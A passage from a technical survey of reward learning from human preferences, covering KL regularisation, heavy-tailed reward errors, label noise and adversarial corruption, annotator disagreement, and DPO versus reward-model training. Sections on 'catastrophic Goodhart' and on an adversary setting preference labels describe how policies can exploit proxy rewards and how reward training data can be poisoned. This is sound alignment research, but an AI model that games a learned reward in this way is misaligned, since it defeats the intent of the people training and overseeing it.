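The approximation error appears squared because a policy's penalised shortfall is β times its KL divergence from the best penalised policy. For a small reward error e, this divergence is about Var(e)/(2β²), so the shortfall is about Var(e)/(2β). If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the shortfall is about 0.005 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 0.1.

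As stated, however, the bound cannot be right, because it contradicts the example with one good response. With e⁴⁰ ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁷ responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1/80, the best penalised policy has a value of 0.5, while a learner that has not found the good response has a value of about zero at most. After 10¹⁶ rounds, the learner has only about a 4% chance of having found it. A class built from nearly orthogonal features can have ε_max = 0.01, and the stated regret per round is then 0.008 times a constant. Adding features makes ε_max and the stated regret arbitrarily small, but the true regret stays at 0.5.

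The error seems to lie in the bonus. A reward class that omits the true reward can bias the fitted reward by much more than ε_max on responses with little data. A bonus wide enough to cover this bias multiplies the misspecification term by D, to about D · ε_max²/β per round. For linear rewards D is roughly d, so this is the square of the familiar ε_max · √d, divided by β.

### KL regularisation when errors are heavy-tailed

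*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that KL regularisation can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

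Suppose that, under the reference policy, the error in the learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. Another policy raises the probability of errors above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average learned reward is higher by about 15, while its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.02 nats. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires even less divergence. If the error instead had an exponential tail with mean 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 12 nats.

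Such a policy behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time, so it gains almost no true reward unless the true reward is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The policy's coverage coefficient is about a million even though its KL divergence is small, so a small KL divergence does not imply good coverage. A penalty on √(C(π) − 1), as in ORPO, would be about 1,000 times its weight and would exceed the gain in proxy reward unless that weight were very small.

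Kwa and colleagues have a positive result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also light-tailed but unbounded, the best penalised policy's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. They acknowledge that the errors are probably not independent of the true reward in practice.

These results do not conflict with the analysis by Hong and colleagues, even after the correction above. Hong and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of at most ε_max everywhere, so no policy can gain more than ε_max from the error. The result from Kwa and colleagues requires errors large enough to make up for their rarity. With a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy is infinite, so the usual closed-form policy does not exist. Hong and colleagues list heavy-tailed errors as an open problem. A formal upper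 limit on the reward is not enough for safety, though, because capping the reward in the example at 20,000 would leave most of the gain in place.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat and ambiguous on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. These models therefore do not seem to allow the theorem's combination of high reward and low KL divergence. However, the tests measured learned rewards, not errors, and sampling gives little information about the extreme tail. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them.

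### Two rewards that the labels cannot separate

Better data or a richer class would eventually help in the cases so far, but neither helps if two possible true rewards produce the same distribution of labels. Suppose that on 5% of prompts annotators choose the more confident of two answers 60% of the time, and that they would do so whether the confident answer is better by 1 or worse by 1. If a policy gives the confident answer with probability q on these prompts, its regret is 0.05(1 − q) in the first case and 0.05q in the second. Every method therefore has an expected regret of at least 0.025 in at least one case, whatever its reward class and however many labels it uses.

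Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, uses a construction of this kind. A fraction α of prompts is hard, two worlds differ only on those prompts, and choosing the wrong world's policy costs γ. Gaikwad states that the regret of any learner with n queries is at least

(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε)

and ε is the bias of the labels on hard prompts. This bound shrinks as n grows, which does not match the paper's own definition of the labels. By that definition, labels favour the truly better answer in one world and the worse answer in the other, so they look identical and the loss never shrinks. The proof instead assumes that labels lean in opposite directions in the two worlds, so that each label on a hard prompt carries some information.

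As a remedy, Gaikwad adds an oracle that identifies the hard prompts, and the learner takes a majority vote over labels from those prompts alone. The learner reaches a regret of η after about log(γ/η)/(2αε²) sampled prompts. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, reducing the regret to 1% of γ takes about 4,600 prompts, of which about 230 are hard and need labels. So few labels are enough because the right response to every hard prompt depends only on which of the two worlds is real.

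If the labels are the same in both worlds, identifying the hard prompts is not enough to remove the loss, because a majority vote gives the same answer in each. The developer also needs labels that depend on the truth, such as labels from experts who can check the confident answers. In the example, experts who are right 60% of the time would distinguish the two worlds with the same number of labels, 230, and the oracle identifies which prompts they should label.

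## When the preference model is wrong or the labels are corrupted

A developer can learn the wrong reward from faulty labels even when the reward class contains the true reward. Random errors at a known rate are the easiest to handle, because the developer can correct for them exactly. Deliberate corruption, an unknown link between rewards and choices, and real disagreement among annotators are progressively harder to correct.

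### Random flips

Suppose annotators press the wrong button with probability q, independently of everything else. If the better response should win with probability p, its observed win rate is q + (1 − 2q)p. With q = 0.2, a true reward difference of 1 produces a win rate of 64% instead of 73%, and even with unlimited data the fitted difference is 0.57. The fitted difference for a single pair cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, however large the true difference is.

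Label flips shrink large reward differences more than small ones, so they can also change the ranking. Suppose A is better than B by 3, and annotators compare the two directly. They compare C with B only through D, where C is better than D by 1.3 and D is better than B by 1.3. A is the best response, since C is only 2.6 above B. With 20% flips, the fit puts A 1.22 above B and C 1.43 above B, so it wrongly ranks C first.

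The correction is simple if q is known. Let z be 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise, and let t be the fitted reward difference. The logistic loss is then log(1 + eᵗ) − z·t, which is linear in the label. Zhou and colleagues replace z with

(z − q)/(1 − 2q),

whose average value is p. With q = 0.2, the labels 1 and 0 become 1.33 and −0.33. The expected loss is the same as with clean labels, and so is its curvature, so the error bound for linear rewards needs little change.

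Correcting for flipped labels adds noise. At a flip rate of q, the statistical error in the bound grows by a factor of c = 1/(1 − 2q), so the developer needs c² times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, which is 2.8 times as many for 20% flips and 25 times for 40%. A wrong value of q also leaves some bias. For example, assuming 10% flips when the rate is 20% turns a true reward difference of 1 into an estimate of 0.72.

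### Privacy, corruption and their order

Some flips are deliberate and protect annotators' privacy. A program can flip each label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before the developer sees it, so that any reported label is at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other. This guarantee is called local differential privacy. At ε = 1, the program flips 27% of labels and c is about 2.2. The correction is exact because the developer sets the flip rate.

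An adversary is harder to deal with. Zhou and colleagues let one inspect the dataset and set the labels of up to a fraction α of the comparisons. If this happens before the privacy step, the error in the reward weights, in the norm used for the linear confidence set, is at most of order

(1/γ) · [ √α + c · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) ] + B√λ.

The new term √α does not shrink as n grows, because an adversary can choose label changes that do not cancel out. Changing αn labels can shift the gradient of the average loss by as much as √α in the norm that the proof uses for label noise.

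The regret of the pessimistic policy is at most this error times a multiple of √(d · κ), where κ is the relative condition number. With 1% corruption, reward differences of up to 2 and all constants set to 1, the corruption term is 0.95 · √(d · κ). For κ = 1 and d = 5 features, this exceeds 2, the largest possible regret. An earlier analysis from 2024 had a corruption term of order α^(1/4), but it also allowed the adversary to change features.

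Rare comparisons are the easiest for an adversary to manipulate. In the opening example, an adversary who controls 4% of the labels can give C any record. If the data cover every feature direction well, the corruption term improves to α/(γξ), where ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected covariance matrix.

The order of corruption and privacy matters because of the correction. If the adversary acts first, the program flips corrupted labels at the same rate as the others, and each changed label moves the corrected label by 1 on average. If the adversary acts on labels that are already private, the correction multiplies each change by c, and the corruption term becomes c√α. At ε = 0.5, c is about 4.1, so corrupting one label after the privacy step has the same effect on the bound as corrupting about 17 labels before it.

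The same algorithm works for both orders, even when the order is unknown. Zhou and colleagues also found the difference in experiments with GPT2-large. They believe the factor c is unavoidable when coverage is uniform, but suspect that √c may be enough otherwise.

### What the sign of a preference reveals

Label flips at an unknown rate are one example of an unknown link function. The link function F converts the difference in reward between two responses into the probability that people prefer the first, and here F is not the logistic function that the developer assumed. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) assumes only that F is smooth and increasing, with a positive slope at zero and F(−t) = 1 − F(t). A win rate above one half then shows which of two responses is better, but not by how much.

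That is enough to find the best response to each prompt separately, but not to choose between policies when one does better on some prompts and worse on others. Suppose a new policy raises the reward by 3 on 30% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, an average gain of 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its responses win only 47% of comparisons with the old policy's, so a majority vote favours the old policy.

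Zhang and Ying avoid this problem by having annotators compare batches of D responses by average reward. In the example, judging two prompts at a time raises the new policy's win rate to 52%. In general, batch comparisons reliably identify the better policy once the difference in value exceeds a threshold ε_D, which is at most of order H/√D, where H is the largest possible reward.

Their algorithm repeats three steps:

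1. Add a small random change, in direction v, to the policy's parameters.
2. Generate N pairs of batches from the old and new policies, and ask which batch in each pair is better.
3. Move the parameters along v if the new policy wins most of the votes, and along −v otherwise.

A direction that raises the reward has a positive inner product with the gradient, so on average the parameters move uphill. After T steps, the expected size of the gradient at a randomly chosen iterate is at most of order

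√d · [ √(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D ],

where d is now the number of policy parameters.

When the link is unknown, the method is guaranteed only to reach a nearly stationary point. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many votes at every step, and reducing the third takes larger batches, which people may be unable to judge. For a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000. The method also needs new labels throughout, so it cannot use a fixed dataset.

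Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, with one comparison per update and 50 random seeds. The other methods all assumed a logistic link, which was correct in half the tests. ZPG, a similar algorithm, inverts the assumed link to estimate the size of each improvement.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
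| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

On HalfCheetah, the wrong link reduced ZPG's return by 22% and Sign-SZPO's by 3%. The reward model did about as badly with the right link, so the link explains little of its poor performance. The policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, far below the size at which √d becomes a serious problem.

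### One reward for annotators who disagree

The same arithmetic applies when the 30% and 70% are groups of annotators instead of prompts. In the next example, each group follows the Bradley–Terry model with its own utilities. The reference policy samples the two responses in each comparison independently, with probabilities of 45% for A, 45% for B and 10% for C.

| Response | Utility for 30% | Utility for 70% | Average utility | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
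|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 52.9% | 1.78 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 54.3% | 1.84 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −1.4 | 17.6% | 0 |

With unlimited data, a single Bradley–Terry reward ranks B first, although A has the higher average utility. It ranks responses by their average win rate against a random response from the data, which is the Borda rule from voting theory. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

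average of P(y ≻ y′) = average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

with y′ drawn from the data distribution. The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so the two rankings agree. The proof requires a separate free score for each response. Halpern and colleagues note that with linear rewards, the fit can even reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

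The ranking also depends on which responses the data contain. Suppose the reference policy writes many paraphrases of C, so that C makes up half of the responses and A and B a quarter each. The fitted rewards become 1.89 for A and 1.73 for B, although nobody's preferences have changed. A larger share of C helps A because A beats C more often than B beats C. Giving less weight to near-duplicates reduces this sensitivity, but the developer must decide which responses count as similar. Many developers instead keep only the majority label for each pair, which leads to the Copeland rule. This rule ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, and it ranks B first here.

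No other way of fitting the same win rates would reliably recover average utility. If every annotator valued B 0.104 above A, A would also win 47.4% of the time, but B would have the higher average utility. Asking each annotator about the pair twice would distinguish this uniform population from the divided one. If each annotator's errors are independent, A would win both times for 32% of annotators in the divided population and 22% in the uniform one. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per annotator identify the whole mix of preferences under mild structural conditions.

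They also bound how much utility the Borda rule can lose. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and annotators prefer one response to another with probability σ(η · utility difference). For large η, the best response can have about η times the average utility of the Borda winner, and this ratio is at most order η². With one comparison per annotator, every method has a worst-case ratio of at least about η/2.

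### Richer features and cyclic preferences

Groups can also disagree in a way that no single ranking describes. Suppose response 1 beats response 2 in two-thirds of comparisons, and 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 at the same rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, no reward can match all three win rates, because the three reward differences would each have to equal log 2 and also add up to zero.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how such cycles interact with a reward model's features. They split the model's excess loss, compared with knowing every win rate exactly, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that make different responses look the same. The agreement cost comes from win rates that the features can distinguish but no single reward can fit. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the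 agreement cost.

Suppose the example has a single binary feature that distinguishes response 2 from the others but not response 1 from response 3. The average win rate between the two groups is one half, which a constant reward fits perfectly. The agreement cost is therefore zero, and the embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison of different responses. If adding a second feature separates all three responses, the embedding loss falls to zero, but the best reward is still constant and the agreement cost rises to 0.057.

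Dong and colleagues conclude that features of intermediate richness can be best. Their lower bound for the agreement cost rises as the lower bound for the embedding loss falls, but the total need not rise. If richer features contain all the information in the simpler ones, any reward based on the simpler ones is still available, so the lowest achievable expected loss cannot increase. Their theorem allows a different result only because it limits the reward differences, and that limit changes with the features.

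On joke ratings and sushi rankings, increasing the dimension lowered the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. Imperfect fitting or limited data, rather than cycles alone, probably explains that minimum. Both are practical reasons to be cautious about rich features.

### Reducing variance with a known reference policy

If the developer generated the responses, their distribution is known even when the preference model is wrong. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use this in variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO). They first train a flexible auxiliary model of preferences, which need not assume a reward. They then fit the ordinary reward model, or a DPO policy, with the loss

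observed loss − predicted loss on the same pairs + predicted loss on new pairs from π_ref.

The predictions use the auxiliary model's label probabilities. Suppose C appears in ten comparisons, but the reference policy would produce four on average. The second term subtracts the predicted loss for all ten, and the third adds it back for four. If the reference policy is right, the second and third terms cancel on average, however poor the auxiliary model is. If the auxiliary model is good, they also remove much of the noise from the random choice of pairs.

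VRPO reduces only the variance of the fitted parameters and does not correct the wrong preference model. It converges to the same parameters as ordinary fitting, and so to the same regret. Ye and colleagues prove that the leading reduction in variance is of order 1/n, and it disappears if the fitted model is correct. They also prove that VRPO reduces regret under further conditions. Some such condition is necessary because, when the limiting parameters do not maximise the true reward, a bias of order 1/n can affect regret as much as the variance does.

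On the HH dataset of dialogues, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's 78–81% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. VRPO's hinge loss does not explain this gain, because DPO with a hinge loss lost to ordinary DPO. The gains on Reddit summaries were modest. The HH gain seems too large to come from variance reduction alone. VRPO also learned from the auxiliary model's judgements of newly generated responses, and its added terms need not have cancelled, because the 1.5-billion-parameter reference model had not produced the original HH responses.

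### Doubly robust preference optimisation

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) change both the goal and the estimator. They maximise a policy's total preference, which is the probability that its response beats one from the reference policy and needs no reward. If g(y, y′) is the true probability that y beats y′ and ĝ is a model of it, total preference has two obvious estimates. One averages ĝ over the policy's responses. The other weights the observed labels by ŵ = π/π̂_ref, where π is the policy and π̂_ref is the developer's estimate of the reference policy.

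Doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO) combines them:

E[ĝ(y, y′)] with y from π, plus the data average of ŵ(y) · (z − ĝ(y, y′)).

(The full version also uses each comparison with the responses swapped, which reduces the variance.) Let w = π/π_ref be the correct weight. The first term has a bias of −E_data[w(g − ĝ)], and the second has a mean of E_data[ŵ(g − ĝ)]. The total bias is therefore

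E_data[(ŵ − w)(g − ĝ)].

It is zero if either the reference policy or the preference model is right. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply.

In the opening example, the policy that always answers A has a total preference of 0.620. Suppose the preference model gives A a 60% chance of being preferred to B or C instead of 73%, and the estimated reference policy writes A 40% of the time instead of 48%.

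| Estimate, with unlimited data | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | 0.552 | −0.068 |
| Weighted labels only | 0.744 | +0.124 |
| Doubly robust | 0.634 | +0.014 |

For a policy class of complexity v, Xu and colleagues bound the shortfall in total preference by order

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (error in π̂_ref) × (error in ĝ).

A similar bound on regret holds under the Bradley–Terry model. The corresponding bound for PPO contains only the reward error, and the one for DPO contains only the reference-policy error.

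These bounds assume that π/π_ref stays below a constant, which can be extremely large for long responses. In practice, Xu and colleagues clip the weights. Clipping makes ŵ inaccurate, so the estimate again depends on the preference model for the clipped responses.

The method is also robust only for its own goal, which is total preference. For a policy that always gives one response, total preference is that response's Borda score against the reference policy. DRPO would therefore choose B in the first dataset of the two-group example, even though A has higher average utility.

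A test on film reviews, where the true total preference was 0.681, confirmed that the estimator is doubly robust. The team replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both. Over 500 simulations, the error was much larger when both were wrong than when at least one was correct. With both wrong, the error barely fell beyond 800 comparisons.

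The training results are encouraging but less specific. On Reddit summaries, where the assumed reference policy was wrong, DRPO won 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. It won 65% against rDPO, which uses the flip correction described above. On HH, DRPO beat PPO 57% of the time with the same reward model and was about level with DPO. A version with a more general preference model did best. On a broader set of instructions, DRPO performed about as well as variants of DPO designed for noisy labels.

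### Several imperfect sources

Developers often combine labels from annotators, experts and other models. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask when more sources help. In each of K rounds, M sources each label a comparison between a response from the learner's current policy and one from a reference policy. Every source can be biased, but its deviations from the ideal preference probabilities total at most ω over all rounds. Regret is the total shortfall in the ideal probability of beating the reference.

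For linear rewards and known effects of each action, as in text generation, their algorithm has regret of order

√(K/M) + ω,

ignoring logarithms and a factor for the number of features. It gives less weight to comparisons about which it is still uncertain, because a biased label does most harm there. Pooling all labels as if they were unbiased can instead lead to regret of order ω√K. With K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 50, the expressions are 100 for the weighted method and 5,000 for pooling.

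Neither term can be removed in general. For ω, Shi and colleagues construct two cases that produce identical labels, as in the earlier example of confident answers. One of two responses is better by ω/K in preference probability, but every source answers at random, so the expected regret is at least ω/2 in one of the two cases. Adding sources does not help, because they can all share the same bias.

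Separating the terms shows when more sources stop helping. In the example, ω = 50 corresponds to an average bias of half a percentage point per label. If the bias were a steady five points, ω would be 500 and would grow in proportion to K, so the average regret per round might not fall, however long training continued. The algorithm also requires an upper bound on ω in advance, and the guarantee fails if the true value is higher.

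## Limited policy classes, and fitting the policy directly

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO). If every policy is allowed, DPO has the same solution as learning a reward first and then optimising a policy for it. Real language models can express only some policies, so the two methods can give very different results.

### Why the two routes agree when every policy is allowed

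The earlier derivation of the DPO loss expressed a reward r through its best penalised policy π_r. The same formula gives every policy π an implicit reward,

r_π(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

If the reference policy gives every response positive probability, the implicit reward of π_r equals r up to a constant for each prompt. That constant cancels in every comparison, so the DPO loss of π_r equals the reward-fitting loss of r.

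Every reward therefore has a matching policy with the same loss, and vice versa. If the fitted reward r̂ minimises the reward loss, then π_r̂ minimises the DPO loss for any dataset size.

The argument also works for restricted classes if they match, meaning that the reward class consists of the implicit rewards of the policy class. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two routes then give the same policy, even if the true reward lies outside both classes. If the classes do not match, the argument can fail because π_r may not be in the policy class.

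*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the equivalence also requires the best penalised policy to make the preferred response the more likely one. Suppose the reference policy makes the better response 100 times less likely than the worse one. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.5, the best penalised policy raises the better response's relative probability by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, so it is still about 14 times less likely. But DPO has the same target, so the equivalence holds even though the condition fails. The example shows that a KL penalty can stop either method from favouring the better response.

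### Bounds for linear rewards and log-linear policies

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares learning a reward model first with fitting the policy directly, for linear rewards with d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, rewards between 0 and 1, and a log-linear reference policy. If every reward feature is a linear combination of policy features, the policy class contains the best penalised policy for every reward in the reward class.

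They measure regret in true reward, without the penalty. Let K be the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. Apart from constants, logarithms and coverage factors, the bounds are

two-stage: βK + √(d_R/n),

DPO: βK + d_P/(βn).

The term βK comes from the penalty. With 4,096 features of each kind and β = 0.1, the other two terms are equal at about 410,000 comparisons. The two-stage bound is smaller below that number and the DPO bound is smaller above it. With four times as many policy features, the crossover moves to about 6.6 million comparisons.

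A developer can shrink β towards zero in the two-stage bound, but not in the DPO bound, which contains 1/β. The best choice for DPO is β = √(d_P/(Kn)), which gives a bound of 2√(K · d_P/n). With tuned penalties, both bounds fall like 1/√n.

DPO's apparent advantage at large n is an artifact of the analysis. If the reward and policy features are the same, the two classes match and both routes return the same policy, with the same regret. The √(d_R/n) term does not reflect the faster 1/n rate that a fixed KL penalty allows. Wu and colleagues trace this rate to *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024). At a fixed β, the fair comparison is therefore between d_R and d_P.

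Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that differs from its best linear approximation by up to ε_max. The two-stage bound gains a term of 2ε_max, which more data do not reduce. The DPO bound gains the smaller of 2ε_max and a constant times

β · KL(π_Π ‖ π*),

where π* is the best penalised policy and π_Π is the best one in the log-linear class. They argue that DPO can make this term vanish by shrinking β like 1/√n, provided that the KL divergence stays bounded.

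It often does not. This term equals the amount by which π_Π falls short of π* in penalised value, by the earlier identity. In the earlier example with responses of 100, 200 and 400 words, a policy that is log-linear in length can give the best response, A, a probability of at most 0.60, because A has the middle length. As β goes to zero, the term approaches 0.40.

The DPO bound also assumes, in effect, that DPO finds the best policy in its class.

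### Which policy DPO converges to

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO generally does not find that policy. With unlimited labels, it converges to the policy that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) · kl( σ(r*(y) − r*(y′)) ‖ σ(r_π(y) − r_π(y′)) ),

where n(y, y′) is the share of comparisons between y and y′, and kl is the KL divergence between two coin flips with those probabilities. If some policy in the class matches every win rate, the sum is zero and the shares do not matter. Otherwise DPO fits the frequently compared pairs at the expense of the others. The two-stage route with an accurate reward instead minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which does not depend on how often annotators compared each pair.

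Their example has three responses with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a uniform reference policy. The policy has a single parameter θ, and gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Its implicit rewards, relative to the worst response, are βθ for the best and −βθ for the middle one, so no policy in the class can give both a higher implicit reward than the worst.

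The table shows the solutions for β = 1. When one pair makes up 90% of the comparisons, the other two make up 5% each.

| Method | Best | Middle | Worst | True reward | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Two-stage, accurate reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| DPO, equal shares | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| DPO, 90% best against middle | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
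| DPO, 90% best against worst | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 2.63 | 2.13 |
| DPO, 90% middle against worst | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 1.76 |

In the last row, most labels correctly favour the middle response over the worst one. The policy can fit them only by lowering θ, which makes the best response less likely. DPO ends up with less true reward than the reference policy, and more labels in the same proportions would not help. The two-stage route with an accurate reward cannot do worse than the reference policy, because the reference policy is one of its options.

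The two-stage route does better here because its reward model is richer than the policy. If the reward model could express only the implicit rewards of this policy class, the two-stage route would reproduce every DPO row in the table.

Shi and colleagues use the same kind of policy class with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, DPO stays at θ = 0 for every β, with a true reward of 0.67, because a change that improves the fit for one good response worsens it for the other. At β = 0.1, the best policy in the class almost always gives one of the good responses, so its true reward is nearly 1. This example contradicts Nika and colleagues' bound for misspecified rewards, because the bound is close to zero with unlimited data and a small β, while DPO's regret is 0.33. In a version with larger rewards, Shi and colleagues show that new comparisons do not help,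 even with a sampling scheme designed for DPO.

### A repair with auxiliary variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset δ(x, y) to the implicit reward. When β is large, the best policy stays close to the reference policy, and it depends on the reward only through

E_ref[r(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y | x)],

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. Adding an offset to the reward does not change the best policy if E_ref[δ · ∇log π_ref] = 0. AuxDPO fits the policy and the offsets together under this condition, so the offsets can absorb the parts of the reward that the policy cannot express.

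In the example, the condition requires δ to be equal for the best and middle responses. The offset can then account for their shared advantage over the worst response, so θ only has to fit the difference of 1 between them. This gives 2βθ = 1, whichever pairs annotators compare most. At β = 10, AuxDPO's θ is 0.050 and the exact two-stage solution is 0.053. At β = 1, they are 0.50 and 1.00, so the repair is accurate only when the penalty is strong.

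For language models, Gopalan and colleagues use two offsets per comparison and enforce the condition with a penalty. The condition contains one equation per trainable parameter, usually far more than there are offsets. If the gradients are linearly independent, the only exact solution sets every offset to zero, which gives ordinary DPO. The offsets then have an effect only because the penalty lets them violate the condition, so the theory does not explain improvements in large models.

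The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 39.3% with AuxDPO, 27.1% with DPO and 25.4% before training. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO scored 52.0% and DPO 46.6%. In separate tests on smaller models, AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when only a small part of the network could change, as one would expect if a restricted policy class caused DPO's weaker results. The experiments did not include two-stage training, so they do not show whether AuxDPO approaches the two-stage solution.

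### When the reward is simpler than the policy

Even if both classes are correct, one route may need fewer comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that matching classes contain the same number of candidates, so the two routes should need the same amount of data. It suggests that a reward model helps when judging a response is simpler than writing one and when simple rewards take less data to learn.

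Shi and colleagues make this idea precise for policies that write one token at a time. The best penalised policy chooses each token with probability proportional to π_ref · exp(q/β), where q is a kind of average of the final reward over the reference policy's possible continuations, with more weight on those with high reward. A reward model only needs to score the finished response, but DPO has to learn q, which combines the reward with the reference policy's behaviour.

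They prove a gap between reward models and DPO for two-token responses, where the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features but q depends on all of them. The mean squared error in reward differences is of order k · log d/n for a reward model and d/n for DPO. The gap may be modest in practice. They cite measurements in which 4.2% to 7.5% of features were enough to fine-tune a reward model. With 4,096 features, k · log d would be only 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than d, ignoring constants.

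Computing the reward-model estimate with this guarantee requires a search over sets of k features, which is computationally hard. The efficient alternative has a bound of √(k · log d/n). The lower bound for DPO, of order d/n, applies only when n is at least of order d², and in that range it is smaller than the efficient method's bound. The proved gap therefore depends on using the computationally hard estimate.

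One experiment used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about safety and overall quality. A separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

### Where each route has the smaller bound

The direct route does better when the policy class contains the best penalised policy but the reward class omits the true reward. Suppose the rewards are again 1, 1 and 0, but every policy is allowed and the worst response's fitted reward must be the average of the other two. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit is a constant reward. The two-stage route then returns the reference policy and earns 0.67, while DPO recovers the best penalised policy and earns nearly 1 at β = 0.1. This case could arise when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as in InstructGPT, which used a reward model with 6 billion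 parameters and a policy with 175 billion.

Shi and colleagues tested both kinds of restriction with GPT-2 Large. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and used the gold reward itself, the two-stage route did better. When the policy was fully trainable but the reward model could train only its last block and output layer, DPO did better. However, DPO received gold labels for new responses during training, while the weak reward model learned from a fixed dataset, so the difference in classes may explain only part of DPO's lead.

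The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recommends a separate reward model when data are scarce or misspecification is the main concern, and DPO when the policy class can capture people's preferences. The advice about misspecification is right for a limited policy class but wrong for a limited reward class.

| Situation | Smaller bound |
|---|---|
| The two classes match | Neither, because both routes give the same policy |
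| Both classes are correct, with the same fixed β | The route with fewer features to fit |
| Both are correct, and the reward is sparse | Two-stage, if the reward fit exploits the sparsity |
| Only the reward class is correct | Two-stage, given enough data to learn the reward |
| Only the policy class is correct | DPO, given enough data, because the two-stage bound keeps the term 2ε_max |
| Neither is correct, and they do not match | Either |

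In the last case, each route returns the best policy in the class for the reward it has fitted, so which route does better depends on the quality of the two fitted rewards. A reward that fits the preference data better can still produce a worse policy. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, fitting the richer reward class gives a reward of 2 to two responses whose true reward is 1. The two-stage policy then moves too far from the reference policy and does worse than DPO, but only by about five millionths of a reward unit.

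## Measuring the uncertainty of neural reward models

Pessimistic methods need a set of rewards that contains the true one, or at least a lower bound that the true reward rarely falls below. The confidence ellipsoid provides this for linear rewards, but nobody can search the whole likelihood set of a neural network. Developers instead use measures that tend to be larger for unfamiliar responses, such as the disagreement among several reward models. Subtracting such a measure from the score does not automatically give a valid lower bound.

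### The last layer as a linear model

A developer can apply the linear theory to the last layer of a neural reward model, using that layer's input, the embedding e(x, y), as the features. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, treat the embedding as fixed and only the final weights as uncertain. Their penalty is

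b · √(e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y)),

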